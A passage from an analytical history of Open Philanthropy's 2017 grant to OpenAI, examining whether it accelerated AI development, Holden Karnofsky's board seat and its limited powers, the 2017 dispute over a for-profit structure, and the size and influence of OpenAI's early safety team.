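These figures are illustrative because OpenAI did not publish a safety budget, but no plausible choice of salaries changes the result. Once the grant began, OpenAI could have paid for a safety team several times larger, so lack of money is a poor explanation for the team's size. OpenAI may have struggled to find suitable people or preferred to spend the money on other research. Either way, most of the grant supported something other than the existing safety team.

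### Did the grant speed up AI development?

Ben Hoffman had warned that a grant large enough to matter would make AI more dangerous. Participants in a later Effective Altruism Forum thread argued over whether the grant had sped up AI progress.

One of them set out the critics' case without fully endorsing it. A board seat looks like a lot to give up, so OpenAI presumably had no better offer. Without the grant, it would have had less money or had to accept less favourable terms from investors. Either could have slowed OpenAI, and AI progress as a whole with it.

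The main reply came from a commenter now shown on the Forum only as anonymous. A mirror of the site lists the comment on the user page of Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant. In a further reply, the commenter recalled serving on the board of Vicarious, the AI startup that Open Philanthropy had considered alongside OpenAI, and Vicarious listed Moskovitz among its directors and advisors. The defence is therefore almost certainly his. He was well placed to know what had happened, but he also had an obvious interest in the answer. Before commenting, he had gone back over messages from around 2016 and talked to Karnofsky.

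Moskovitz thought critics were assuming that OpenAI might never have got started without the grant, a possibility he put at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, or the original donors might have given more. He disagreed that the board seat was a large concession, because young organisations commonly offer seats to their major backers. He remembered Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not". He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI development, and doubted that it had sped it up.

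Another participant argued that a modest sum could still have mattered, because nobody can predict which experiments in frontier research will succeed. OpenAI needed an impressive result before its money ran out, or it might not have persuaded Microsoft to invest $1 billion. The participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning. The chance of at least one win in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

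The participant made up those odds for the sake of argument, but OpenAI's fundraising total gives a value for *n*. With $135 million, OpenAI could make 135 draws and would have a 74% chance of success. Without the $30 million grant, it could make 105 draws and would have a 65% chance. On these assumptions, the grant adds nine percentage points, or less if other donors would have replaced part of the money. The participant accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more than $30 million.

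Moskovitz objected to treating success as all or nothing. He argued that a laboratory with weaker results could have raised less money, or accepted a lower valuation, and kept going until it had something better to show. He said investors in Vicarious had needed only an exciting story and some smaller milestones. He also said OpenAI should have been able to draw on the founders' commitments of up to $1 billion if it needed to.

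OpenAI's tax returns show that it had already raised $13.8 million and spent $11.2 million in 2016, so Moskovitz is clearly right that the grant did not bring OpenAI into existence. The critics are right that the grant gave OpenAI more time before its cash ran out, and Moskovitz's own account of what would have happened without it assumes the same. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, the full $30 million would have covered about seven months.

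His claim about the founders' commitments is much weaker. OpenAI received only about 13% of the $1 billion as donations, even counting Open Philanthropy's money. Musk had offered to cover any shortfall but withheld funds just as OpenAI needed them. Reid Hoffman's help shows that another donor would step in during an emergency, but it is less clear that he or anyone else would have added $10 million a year for three years.

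The returns are less useful after 2018 because much of OpenAI's work moved to a new company in 2019. The nonprofit's spending fell to $3.3 million that year, according to ProPublica. The returns also can't show what terms OpenAI would have accepted from investors if it had had less money, or whether a slower OpenAI would have made much difference to the rest of the field.

The effect of forming a for-profit company earlier is the hardest to judge. Investors could provide far more money than donors, so the grant may have slowed OpenAI down if it let the laboratory put off seeking investment. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, so $30 million could only have delayed the need for investors. The timing of a move to a for-profit company does seem to have been undecided. According to notes of a discussion on 6 November 2017, published in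 OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp", a for-profit company with a public mission, but could also have been content with a nonprofit.

Yet the founders were already trying to create a for-profit company that autumn, with the grant in place. They were held up by a disagreement with Musk, not by financial comfort. Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and he later suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla. The critics' point about worse terms seems most plausible here, although none of them mentioned this episode. With $10 million less in 2017, OpenAI would have had less time to refuse Musk, and it might have ended up under his control or as part of Tesla. It is unclear whether that would have made AI development faster or slower.

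Moskovitz's hope that Open Philanthropy slowed things down depends on both the money and whether Karnofsky changed OpenAI's decisions from his seat on the board. Moskovitz said publicly only that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them.

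## Holden Karnofsky's seat on the OpenAI board

Karnofsky could have encouraged OpenAI's leaders to think about safety without holding any position there. The board seat gave him a vote, a right to information and a formal responsibility to oversee safety and governance. OpenAI's bylaws set out the vote and the right to information in detail, but there is little public evidence of how he carried out that responsibility.

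### What one director could do

OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws treated all directors alike, so the grant that came with Karnofsky's seat gave him no extra powers. The directors, who were also the only voting members, elected the board each year by majority vote and could remove a colleague at any time "with or without cause". The bylaws gave Open Philanthropy no right to keep Karnofsky on the board or choose his successor. Open Philanthropy published no promise to that effect, though it may have obtained one privately.

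A board meeting needed more than half of the directors to attend, and a majority of those present could make a decision. On a board of five, three directors could hold a meeting and two of them could carry a vote. A single director could not veto a budget, a research programme or the release of a new system.

Karnofsky's closest thing to a veto was a rule that the board could act without meeting only if every director agreed in writing. By refusing, he could force the others to meet, but the president or any two directors could call a meeting at 48 hours' notice, so a lone objector could delay most decisions by only a couple of days. Votes on who sat on the board lacked even this protection, because the members could act in writing, without a meeting or notice, as soon as a majority had signed. On a board of five, three signatures could have removed Karnofsky before he heard of the proposal.

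Altman and Musk had once considered a stronger safeguard. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an October 2015 email, an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, in which Altman proposed a separate Safety Board. He and Musk would be its first members, with up to three more to follow, and it would hold the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. OpenAI's bylaws, which followed three months later, did not create this board.

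Unlike an ordinary donor, Karnofsky could inspect OpenAI's books and records for purposes related to his role as a director, so he could find out how much it was spending on safety. He could also call a special meeting if one other director joined him. But he owed his duties as a director to OpenAI and its mission, not to Open Philanthropy. The president ran OpenAI from day to day, subject to the board's control, so the staff would normally have chosen the experiments.

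### The board year by year

OpenAI's tax returns, as ProPublica reproduces them, list the directors who served at any point in each year.

| Year | Directors listed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Sam Altman, Chris Clark, Elon Musk |
| 2017 | Altman, Greg Brockman, Clark, Holden Karnofsky, Musk |
| 2018 | Altman, Brockman, Adam D'Angelo, Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Musk (until February), Sue Yoon |
| 2019 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Yoon |
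| 2020 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Shivon Zilis |
| 2021 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd, Karnofsky, McCauley, Helen Toner, Zilis |

Clark was OpenAI's chief operating officer, and D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Zilis worked for Musk and had been his link to OpenAI. Hurd was a Republican politician and former CIA officer. Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. OpenAI did not pay Karnofsky in any of these years.

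The official lists of directors are incomplete. The registration form California received in August 2017 omits Karnofsky, perhaps because OpenAI had copied an old list. The returns describe Sutskever only as research director until 2021, but Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reports that OpenAI named him as a director in a March 2019 blog post. That post named eight directors, one more than the 2016 bylaws allowed, so the members had presumably raised the limit by then.

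Karnofsky therefore had about a fifth of the votes at the end of 2017 and about an eighth by March 2019. His vote probably mattered most in early 2018, after Musk resigned in February and before D'Angelo joined in late April. OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of its principles, in that period. Loeber lists only Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky on the board immediately after Musk left. The other three, all founders of OpenAI, could still outvote Karnofsky.

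### The planned role

Emails in *OpenAI Email Archives* show that in June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman suggested a governing group of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's backers. The five would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when the answer was not obvious. Musk agreed, but the group was never formed. The proposal makes Moskovitz's memory of a friendly invitation in 2017 more believable, because Altman had already wanted him involved.

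Karnofsky's own role was more modest. According to Open Philanthropy, he expected to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings, and to advocate three things:

- work on alignment, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done"
- intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause in future
- high-quality basic research

Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups focused on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute. The bylaws required only one board meeting a year, so if Karnofsky kept to his plan, he would have had far more chances to influence people by talking to them in the office than by voting. He could have talked to researchers before they settled on a project, and reminded the leaders about safety when there was no formal decision to make.

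The agenda did not favour any particular approach to alignment. It also allowed that there might be little promising work to do, which would have been a reason not to press OpenAI for a larger team. Basic research could help with safety, but it could equally make AI systems more capable. An advocate with these aims might have led OpenAI to pay more attention to alignment while letting its researchers choose which problems to work on.

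Open Philanthropy did not name the director who was to share oversight of safety and governance with Karnofsky. The director is also not identified in OpenAI's tax returns, Loeber's timeline or Field's account of the trial exhibits. The 2016 return lists Musk, Altman and Clark as directors, and Brockman joined them sometime in 2017. The identity matters because Musk would have had a major donor's influence in the role but left within a year, whereas Altman or Brockman would have been overseeing work he also helped manage.

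It is also unclear whether the pair had any authority of their own. The bylaws allowed the board to form a committee and delegate most of its powers to it. A committee needed a majority of its members to act, so on a committee of two, each director could have blocked the other. The full board could still have overruled them both. If the board had not delegated any powers to them, the two could have questioned staff and made recommendations, but any binding decision would have needed the board's support.

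### What Karnofsky did on the board

Karnofsky has spoken about the seat only in general terms. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a "crucial early time", but he did not describe a decision he had changed. He believed taking part in early decisions had brought benefits, and he did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents.

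Confidentiality may explain some of this reticence. Moskovitz, defending the grant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, said he was unsure what anyone could share "for legal reasons". He added that it is hard to show what one board member changed, since nobody can observe what the board would have decided without that member. Another participant remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to positive changes, but that a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from describing them.

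This last claim is weak evidence. It is one person's memory of a remark by someone whose employer had made the grant, and outsiders can't check it. The same confidentiality would have hidden a record of failure. It is reasonable to believe that Karnofsky raised safety regularly, since that was his stated purpose and Moskovitz confirms it. But there is no public evidence that he caused OpenAI to start, expand or drop a particular line of safety research.

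An email that OpenAI released during the litigation gives some idea of what Musk, another director, heard about its work. In June 2017, three months after the grant, OpenAI's research director, Sutskever, began sending Musk updates every two weeks, partly to make better use of his visits. Musk was OpenAI's largest donor. The first update had sections on computing power, the video game Dota 2, learning new games, robotics and agents that improve by competing with each other. Sutskever also mentioned some smaller projects without describing them, but he did not report on safety research. Karnofsky may have received different updates, or heard about safety in person.

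By July 2023 Karnofsky was working on a different way to influence AI companies. In an interview transcribed in Podchaser's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), he said he was on leave from Open Philanthropy to explore safety standards under which companies would not build or release systems that tests had shown to be too dangerous. Companies or regulators could set these standards, which would not depend on an individual's standing with a company's board.

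### The 2017 fight over control

In the summer and autumn of 2017, the founders argued over a for-profit company, the biggest governance question of Karnofsky's first year. He was supposed to oversee governance, but he is not listed as a sender or recipient of the negotiating emails that Field describes. In the most important of them, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Altman, Zilis and Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, were also on the exchange.

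The proposals for the new company's board did not mention Karnofsky either. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for Altman, Brockman and himself. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and expected the board to grow to about 12. Bloomberg Government reports the same arrangement from Musk's trial testimony, with one seat for each of the other three founders. Karnofsky might have had one of the remaining five or so seats, but the founders apparently saw no need to reserve one for him or for Open Philanthropy.

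Karnofsky had some power in this dispute because the nonprofit's bylaws let directors vote as members on any transfer of substantially all its assets. He would have had a vote if the founders had agreed on a new company and tried to move everything into it, but the talks collapsed first.

Karnofsky's name comes up once, in a September 2017 email from Zilis to Musk. She wrote that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This is the most specific evidence that Open Philanthropy used money to influence OpenAI after making the grant. But Musk heard it third-hand. Altman also told the others that month that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, so he had a reason to mention a donor who might pay to keep it.

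If the report is accurate, Karnofsky was trying to influence OpenAI's legal form, not its choice of safety problems. He was also relying on the prospect of new money, which a donor without a board seat could have offered, though the seat would have helped him learn of the plan early. OpenAI did remain a nonprofit for another year and a half, but Musk's ultimatum explains this at least as well as Karnofsky's offer. That month, Musk had told the others to either leave or continue as a nonprofit, and had said he would stop funding them until they firmly committed to staying.

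In January 2018, when Karnofsky was a director, Musk called the board situation "very weak" and asked for "highly credible people" to join. When he decided to leave the next month, he apparently told Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together on a video call. The founders still seem to have been settling OpenAI's largest questions among themselves, with little involvement from the formal board.

The trial record may exaggerate this impression, since the case was about Musk's dealings with OpenAI and the lawyers chose exhibits accordingly. Conversations during Karnofsky's weekly visits would not have appeared in Musk's correspondence. Karnofsky does not appear in the exhibits added in *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026), a later version of Field's list. *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) names seven witnesses in its account of the unsealed depositions, including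 Toner and McCauley but not Karnofsky.

### Review, renewal and departure

Open Philanthropy's planned thorough review was due in early 2020. In April 2024, its grant page still described this review and the yearly ones as plans, and gave no results. Staff may have completed the reviews privately or discussed them elsewhere, but readers could not learn from the page whether the partnership had worked.

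The public record is enough to answer some of the questions Open Philanthropy set for the review. OpenAI was clearly still one of the leading AI laboratories in 2020. It is harder to judge whether its leaders still agreed with Open Philanthropy about AI risk, and if Zilis's email is right, they had disagreed about the for-profit plan within six months of the grant. Open Philanthropy offered nothing that an outsider could test on the most important question, which was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

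Open Philanthropy is very unlikely to have renewed the grant at the original $10 million a year. According to tax returns on ProPublica, the OpenAI nonprofit received $2.7 million in contributions in 2020, about $3,000 in 2021 and less than $2,000 in 2022. According to a comment published with Loeber's timeline, the agreement over the seat lasted only three years. By 2020 OpenAI could raise money from investors, so the lack of a renewal does not show that Open Philanthropy was dissatisfied.

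Karnofsky stayed on the board for roughly another year and a half. Neither the grant nor the bylaws guaranteed him a place, so his staying is a modest sign that the other directors valued his contribution, or at least did not find him obstructive. For about a third of his time on the board, Open Philanthropy had no instalments left with which to pressure OpenAI.

Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021 without a public announcement at the time. *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI*, a forum discussion, quotes a version of OpenAI's website that listed him alongside Hurd, who had joined in May. Toner joined on 8 September, and Loeber found that OpenAI replaced Karnofsky's name with hers on the website between October and November. The exact date he resigned remains unclear. He cited a potential conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped start Anthropic.

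That conflict had existed for months, while Karnofsky remained a director of OpenAI and his wife helped build a competitor. He may have stepped out of discussions that affected both companies, but neither he nor OpenAI publicly explained how they handled the conflict.

The Amodeis' departure may also have directly tested the board seat's influence. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report that the researchers who founded Anthropic had first gone to the board to try to push Altman out, which did not succeed. Karnofsky was on that board and his brother-in-law led the group, so at least one director knew their concerns well. How he responded is unknown. Removing Altman would have required a majority. In November 2023, four of the six directors, including Toner, dismissed him, but he returned within days.

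Loeber concluded that Karnofsky had picked Toner to take over his seat, which seemed permanent. But according to the published comment, Karnofsky could have nominated her but could not have forced the others to accept her. The bylaws support the comment, since only the members could fill a vacancy. Toner's background may well have helped her candidacy, but Open Philanthropy did not own a seat it could pass to her.

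### Paul Christiano's appointment in 2026

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as the original nonprofit is now called. Christiano, the former Open Philanthropy advisor, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that runs OpenAI's business. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

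Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, which governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the company. Karnofsky's responsibilities had also included safety, but Open Philanthropy didn't name the person who would share them or say what powers the two would have. Christiano has one of the board's 11 votes, a smaller share than Karnofsky had in 2017, but his seat on a named committee with a stated responsibility gives him a clearer basis for demanding information or questioning a decision.

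Christiano's seat did not come with a grant. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page, OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's Attorney General required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline. A public authority therefore created the opening, whereas Open Philanthropy negotiated Karnofsky's seat privately. Christiano has no donor relationship with OpenAI to maintain, but he also has no funder's money to offer or withhold.

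He has a different conflict of interest, because he is a senior technical advisor at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models. The Foundation announced that he would recuse himself at the Center from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Open Philanthropy announced no such recusal for Karnofsky in 2017.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) was also more open about his concerns than Karnofsky had been. He estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally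 verifiable behavior and results".

The new arrangement still depends on other people's votes and on the committee's resources. *OpenAI Report Card* says that all of the Foundation's 11 directors except Christiano and Kolter also sit on the company's board. The agreement with California requires the Foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources, but outside watchdogs have questioned whether it has done so.

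## The safety team inside the nonprofit, 2016 to 2018

When Karnofsky joined the board in 2017, the safety team he was to help oversee consisted of Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Both had joined OpenAI before the grant, so Open Philanthropy's money did not create the team, though it may have helped it grow. By November 2018 the team had about six members. OpenAI published little about the team's formal position, and most of the evidence comes from interviews with its members, later journalism and emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit.

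### From two people to about six

Christiano joined first, and Brockman welcomed him in a 2016 *Team update* as a Berkeley PhD student who had written extensively about AI safety. Amodei arrived that summer from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In August, OpenAI introduced him as a lead author of the speech recognition system Deep Speech 2 and a main co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By early 2017, according to a later *Team update*, OpenAI had 45 people, and Christiano, who had started as an intern, was working there full-time. In the same update, OpenAI welcomed Tom Brown, a startup founder and engineer who soon began working with Christiano and Amodei.

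Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei that July for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei said the safety team was "so far, myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due to start in a few weeks. OpenAI had about 55 staff, so the two made up a little under 4% of them. When Wiblin later suggested that about 5% of the staff worked on safety, Amodei answered that "three or four people" were doing technical work on it.

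Both counts can be right if the larger one includes people outside the team. Brown is the most likely addition, since he had just written a paper with Amodei and Christiano on learning from human preferences. Counting him would make three people, or about 5% of the staff, and counting the new recruit as well would make four, or 7%. Amodei did not name the recruit, but it may have been Geoffrey Irving, whom he called a friend in the interview and who wrote a 2018 paper on AI safety with him and Christiano.

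A broad definition of safety would give an even higher number, because it would include reliability research such as defending against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a system misread them. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever told Musk, in an email that OpenAI later released, that OpenAI's defence against them was starting to work on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. He did not say who was doing this work. He expected to "completely solve the problem" by the end of August. Well over a year later, many researchers were still trying to solve it, according to Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI engineer who had moved to Google Brain to work on it.

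Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Olsson in *PhD or programming?* together with Daniel Ziegler, a research engineer who had joined OpenAI's safety team about four months earlier. Ziegler said the team had "like six people", with a couple more about to join, and named Josh Achiam as a colleague. OpenAI's total staff at that point is less certain. In January 2018 Brockman planned for 100 people by the end of the year, and the tax return for 2018 listed 113 employees.

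| | Early 2017 | July 2017 | November 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 2 | 2 | about 6 |
| Due to join | unknown | 1 | about 2 |
| OpenAI staff | 45 | about 55 | 100 to 113 |
| Team's share of staff | 4% | 4% | 5% to 6% |

The safety team tripled in size over 16 months, gaining about four people. OpenAI's staff roughly doubled in the same period, so the team's share of the staff rose slightly.

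Amodei blamed the slow growth on a shortage of talent. He told Wiblin that plenty of people cared about safety but few of them were also very strong at machine learning, and that OpenAI would not lower its standards for safety applicants. But Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. The grant could have paid for more researchers, but OpenAI's salaries may have been too low to attract the people Amodei wanted.

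By late 2018 the team had enough work to seek a software engineer who needed no machine learning experience. Ziegler said it had just advertised the job, which would include building a website to collect training data from people and making experiments run faster.

Ziegler had come to AI safety through effective altruism. He took leave from a Stanford PhD after two weeks, and later spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview by reading and reproducing research papers from a list Achiam compiled. MIRI also offered him a job, but he thought OpenAI's safety team had the most promising approach. 80,000 Hours was coaching other people who wanted jobs like this. Open Philanthropy's staff came from much the same community, so OpenAI could hire researchers who shared the funder's concerns without the funder taking part in the hiring.

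### One research group among several

According to Ziegler, the Dota and robotics teams each concentrated on one large project, while the safety team and the multi-agent team, which studied how AI agents interact, ran several small projects with one or two researchers on each. Most of OpenAI was trying to make AI more capable, and the safety team tried to use those advances to build aligned systems. In November 2017 Amodei's title was "Team Lead for Safety Research", and the team worked on both robustness and alignment, according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017).

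Amodei also did general research, partly to keep up with the field. He worked on Universe, a platform on which AI agents could play thousands of browser games, and hoped to use it for safety experiments. A researcher could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and study its mistakes. But the platform's many parallel programs fell out of sync, which made it hard to use for machine learning, and by July 2017 OpenAI was scaling it back. The safety team lost a promising test bed, and decisions like this about other people's projects could influence its research as much as a funder's wishes could.

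Amodei's role at OpenAI grew. To Vima describes him as research director during the early work on the GPT language models, although the tax returns still gave Sutskever that title. In November 2019 Altman agreed to make him vice president of research. The promotion gave a safety researcher more say over OpenAI's work as a whole, but it also made him responsible for increasing the capabilities that worried him. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) reported that OpenAI had several safety teams by May 2020, one of them under Christiano.

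No public document from 2016 to 2018 states who Amodei reported to. Sutskever directed research and Brockman was chief technology officer, so Amodei probably reported to one of them. Altman's email to the board about the 2019 promotion supports this, because he said in it that Amodei would report directly to him, and he would have had little reason to announce that if Amodei already did.

Amodei's relations with Brockman and Sutskever were poor by then. In 2017 Musk asked the two to list what each employee had contributed, and OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 employees, several times the number on the safety team. There is no public evidence that any safety researchers lost their jobs. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel. When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei and Altman agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever's leadership. Amodei said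 he would stay if Altman promised that the two would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he did a bad job, which Amodei felt conflicted with the promise.

Amodei had considered leaving before. In autumn 2017 a policy adviser he had hired proposed to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory help coordinate AI companies and governments. This gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly, but To Vima does not report whether Amodei's reaction was the reason.

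If this later account is accurate, Amodei's main source of power was his ability to resign. The safety team had only two or three members in autumn 2017, and losing its leader would have badly damaged OpenAI's claim to take safety seriously. A threat to resign might stop a plan that Amodei found intolerable, but he could not use it every time he wanted a slower schedule or another experiment.

There is no public evidence that the team had formal authority to stop or delay anything. Altman's early proposals for a Safety Board and for compulsory board approval of dangerous releases did not make it into the bylaws. Neither Amodei nor Ziegler described any safety review that OpenAI had to complete before training or releasing a system. Amodei, who led the team, did not seem to want such authority either. He told Wiblin in 2017 that he wasn't trying to slow AI progress and that his work might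 even speed it up a little, though Moskovitz later hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI development.

The team could reach the board without Karnofsky. Brockman and Chris Clark, two of the five directors in 2017, worked at OpenAI, and Altman was closely involved. In an office of 55 people, Amodei could simply talk to them. But they also managed the laboratory, so they would be judging complaints about their own decisions. Karnofsky had no job at OpenAI and was responsible for overseeing its safety work. He also shared a house with both members of the team when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. This made him the obvious person to approach about a disagreement with management. It is unknown whether they ever did, and there is no sign that the team reported to the board regularly.

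### The case for working inside a leading laboratory

Amodei gave Wiblin two reasons for doing safety research at a laboratory that was trying to build AGI. The first was that safety researchers needed to be at the forefront of AI to do the work well. The second was that a leading laboratory could more easily put their methods into the final system, while researchers elsewhere would have to persuade the system's builders to adopt them.

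Amodei's first reason came partly from his experience with speech recognition. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could transcribe Americans almost perfectly but do terribly with British or Indian accents, without warning that it was failing. He thought researchers could study this kind of failure in current systems and apply what they learned to more powerful ones. He had found much existing writing on AI safety too abstract to act on, and believed that people easily fool themselves when they can't test their ideas with experiments.

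He also thought that some of the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI. If so, delaying AGI would only postpone the rush to solve them. It would also strengthen the case for having safety researchers inside the laboratory, because by then they would already know the systems and the people building them. Amodei said he wanted to keep doing research until AGI arrived.

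Another benefit was cooperation between laboratories. Amodei had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and the two safety teams were already doing research together. He hoped such friendships would make conflict less likely, but admitted it would be harder to include the many organisations that might join in once AI became powerful.

Machine learning went on to produce the most capable AI systems, so Amodei's argument for studying it closely has held up well. His argument about the final system was weaker, because it assumed that the laboratory would listen to its safety team. OpenAI's safety team had no formal authority, so its influence depended on the goodwill of OpenAI's leaders.

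Ben Hoffman's objection that a leading laboratory makes AI more dangerous by advancing it also counts against the argument. Amodei accepted that more time would always be better if safety were the only consideration, but said that the whole field set the pace and he had little control over it. That answer is less convincing from someone at OpenAI than it would be from a researcher at an ordinary university, because Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI one of only two clear leaders in the race to transformative AI.

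Amodei was also less pessimistic than some others who worried about AI risk. He rejected the view, which he associated with MIRI, that disaster was the default outcome. He thought there might be a better than even chance that people would see how to make AGI safe as they got closer to it. He compared safety research to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue.

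### Colleagues' doubts

According to Amodei, most people at OpenAI were worried about safety or at least thought it worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. He had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the human preferences paper partly to change their minds. Some colleagues said they now understood what safety research could look like, while others thought the work was ordinary machine learning and could not see what it had to do with AGI.

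Amodei admitted that the sceptics might be right, and that future systems could be so different that his research would be irrelevant to their safety. In that case, he argued, he would have done some worthwhile machine learning and people could work on safety later. If the research did matter, an early start would be very valuable. This is a good reason to fund a team of two, because OpenAI would lose little if the work proved irrelevant. It is a weaker reason to move a large part of the laboratory into safety research, because OpenAI would then lose much more.

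Olsson, by contrast, had the impression after joining OpenAI that there were "not that many people thinking extremely seriously about the long term". She may have been talking about AI researchers in general as well as her colleagues. Her remark is compatible with Amodei's, because people can support safety research without thinking about it much.

OpenAI's leaders were more ambitious, at least in what they told donors. In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI must put "increasing effort into the safety/control problem", because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He suggested that safety work elsewhere was a "fig leaf", a criticism he attributed to Musk. He believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Christiano, who was doing the research, had given his own approach only about a 50% chance of working.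 Brockman had a reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to keep Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, from leaving. But the safety team did grow that year.

These doubts probably influenced the kind of research the team did. A project was more likely to win over sceptical colleagues if it produced results on systems they already knew, such as agents playing video games. Amodei preferred that kind of research anyway, and OpenAI had the software and expertise for it. Open Philanthropy could have welcomed the resulting papers without influencing the choice of topic.

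### The coin sale of January 2018

The clearest surviving evidence of the safety team's influence concerns fundraising. In January 2018 OpenAI's leaders were considering an initial coin offering, which raises money by selling newly created digital tokens. The associated documents describe a way for buyers to pay for computing in advance. OpenAI says that the aim was to raise $10 billion, nearly 200 times what the nonprofit spent that year, and that the plan would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. It also says that Musk agreed to the idea in mid-January.

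In a 21 January email published in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman warned Musk that he had spoken to some of the safety team and found "a lot of concerns" about the sale and its possible unintended effects. He planned to consult the whole staff in confidence the next day because he thought it important to win their support and let them comment early. Musk replied "Absolutely" within an hour, apparently agreeing to the consultation.

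In September 2017, according to Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, Altman complained that Brockman and Sutskever were distracting the staff by telling them so much about the negotiations over a for-profit company. Four months later he was asking the staff for their opinions before making a decision, and he had gone to members of the safety team first.

Musk rejected the coin sale on 31 January, saying it would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone involved. Brockman replied that night that Musk's decision matched "the evolution of our own thinking", and that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering. On 25 March Zilis confirmed to Musk that OpenAI had dropped the plan.

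The safety team therefore objected at least ten days before Musk refused, and OpenAI abandoned the sale. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* covers Musk's objection but omits the team's earlier one, which makes the decision look more like his alone. His refusal alone might well have ended the plan. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not revive it after he left in February, which suggests they had changed their minds, as Brockman said.

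It is much less clear that the safety team changed them. The emails include Altman's one-sentence summary but no message from the team itself, and nobody recorded what the rest of the staff said the next day. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's leaders concluded they could raise the money in a less controversial way, since Brockman reported in his email a "very large appetite" among potential backers for investing in OpenAI. By March Altman was considering an arrangement in which companies would invest in return for profits of up to 50 times their stake, so if the team objected to outside investors in general, its objection did not prevail.

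The team's concerns were probably one of several reasons to drop a plan that was already in trouble. Altman took the concerns seriously enough to pass them on to OpenAI's largest donor, but nothing suggests that he needed the team's consent.

Karnofsky neither sent nor received these emails. He had reportedly objected to a for-profit company in September, so he may have disliked a coin sale that relied on one, and he could easily have heard about it from Amodei. But Altman learned of the safety team's objection by speaking to the researchers himself, and he passed it on to Musk. The team did not need Open Philanthropy's board seat to be heard on this occasion, though having a safety-minded funder on the board may have made Altman more inclined to ask.

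## The problems the team chose: human preferences, amplification and debate

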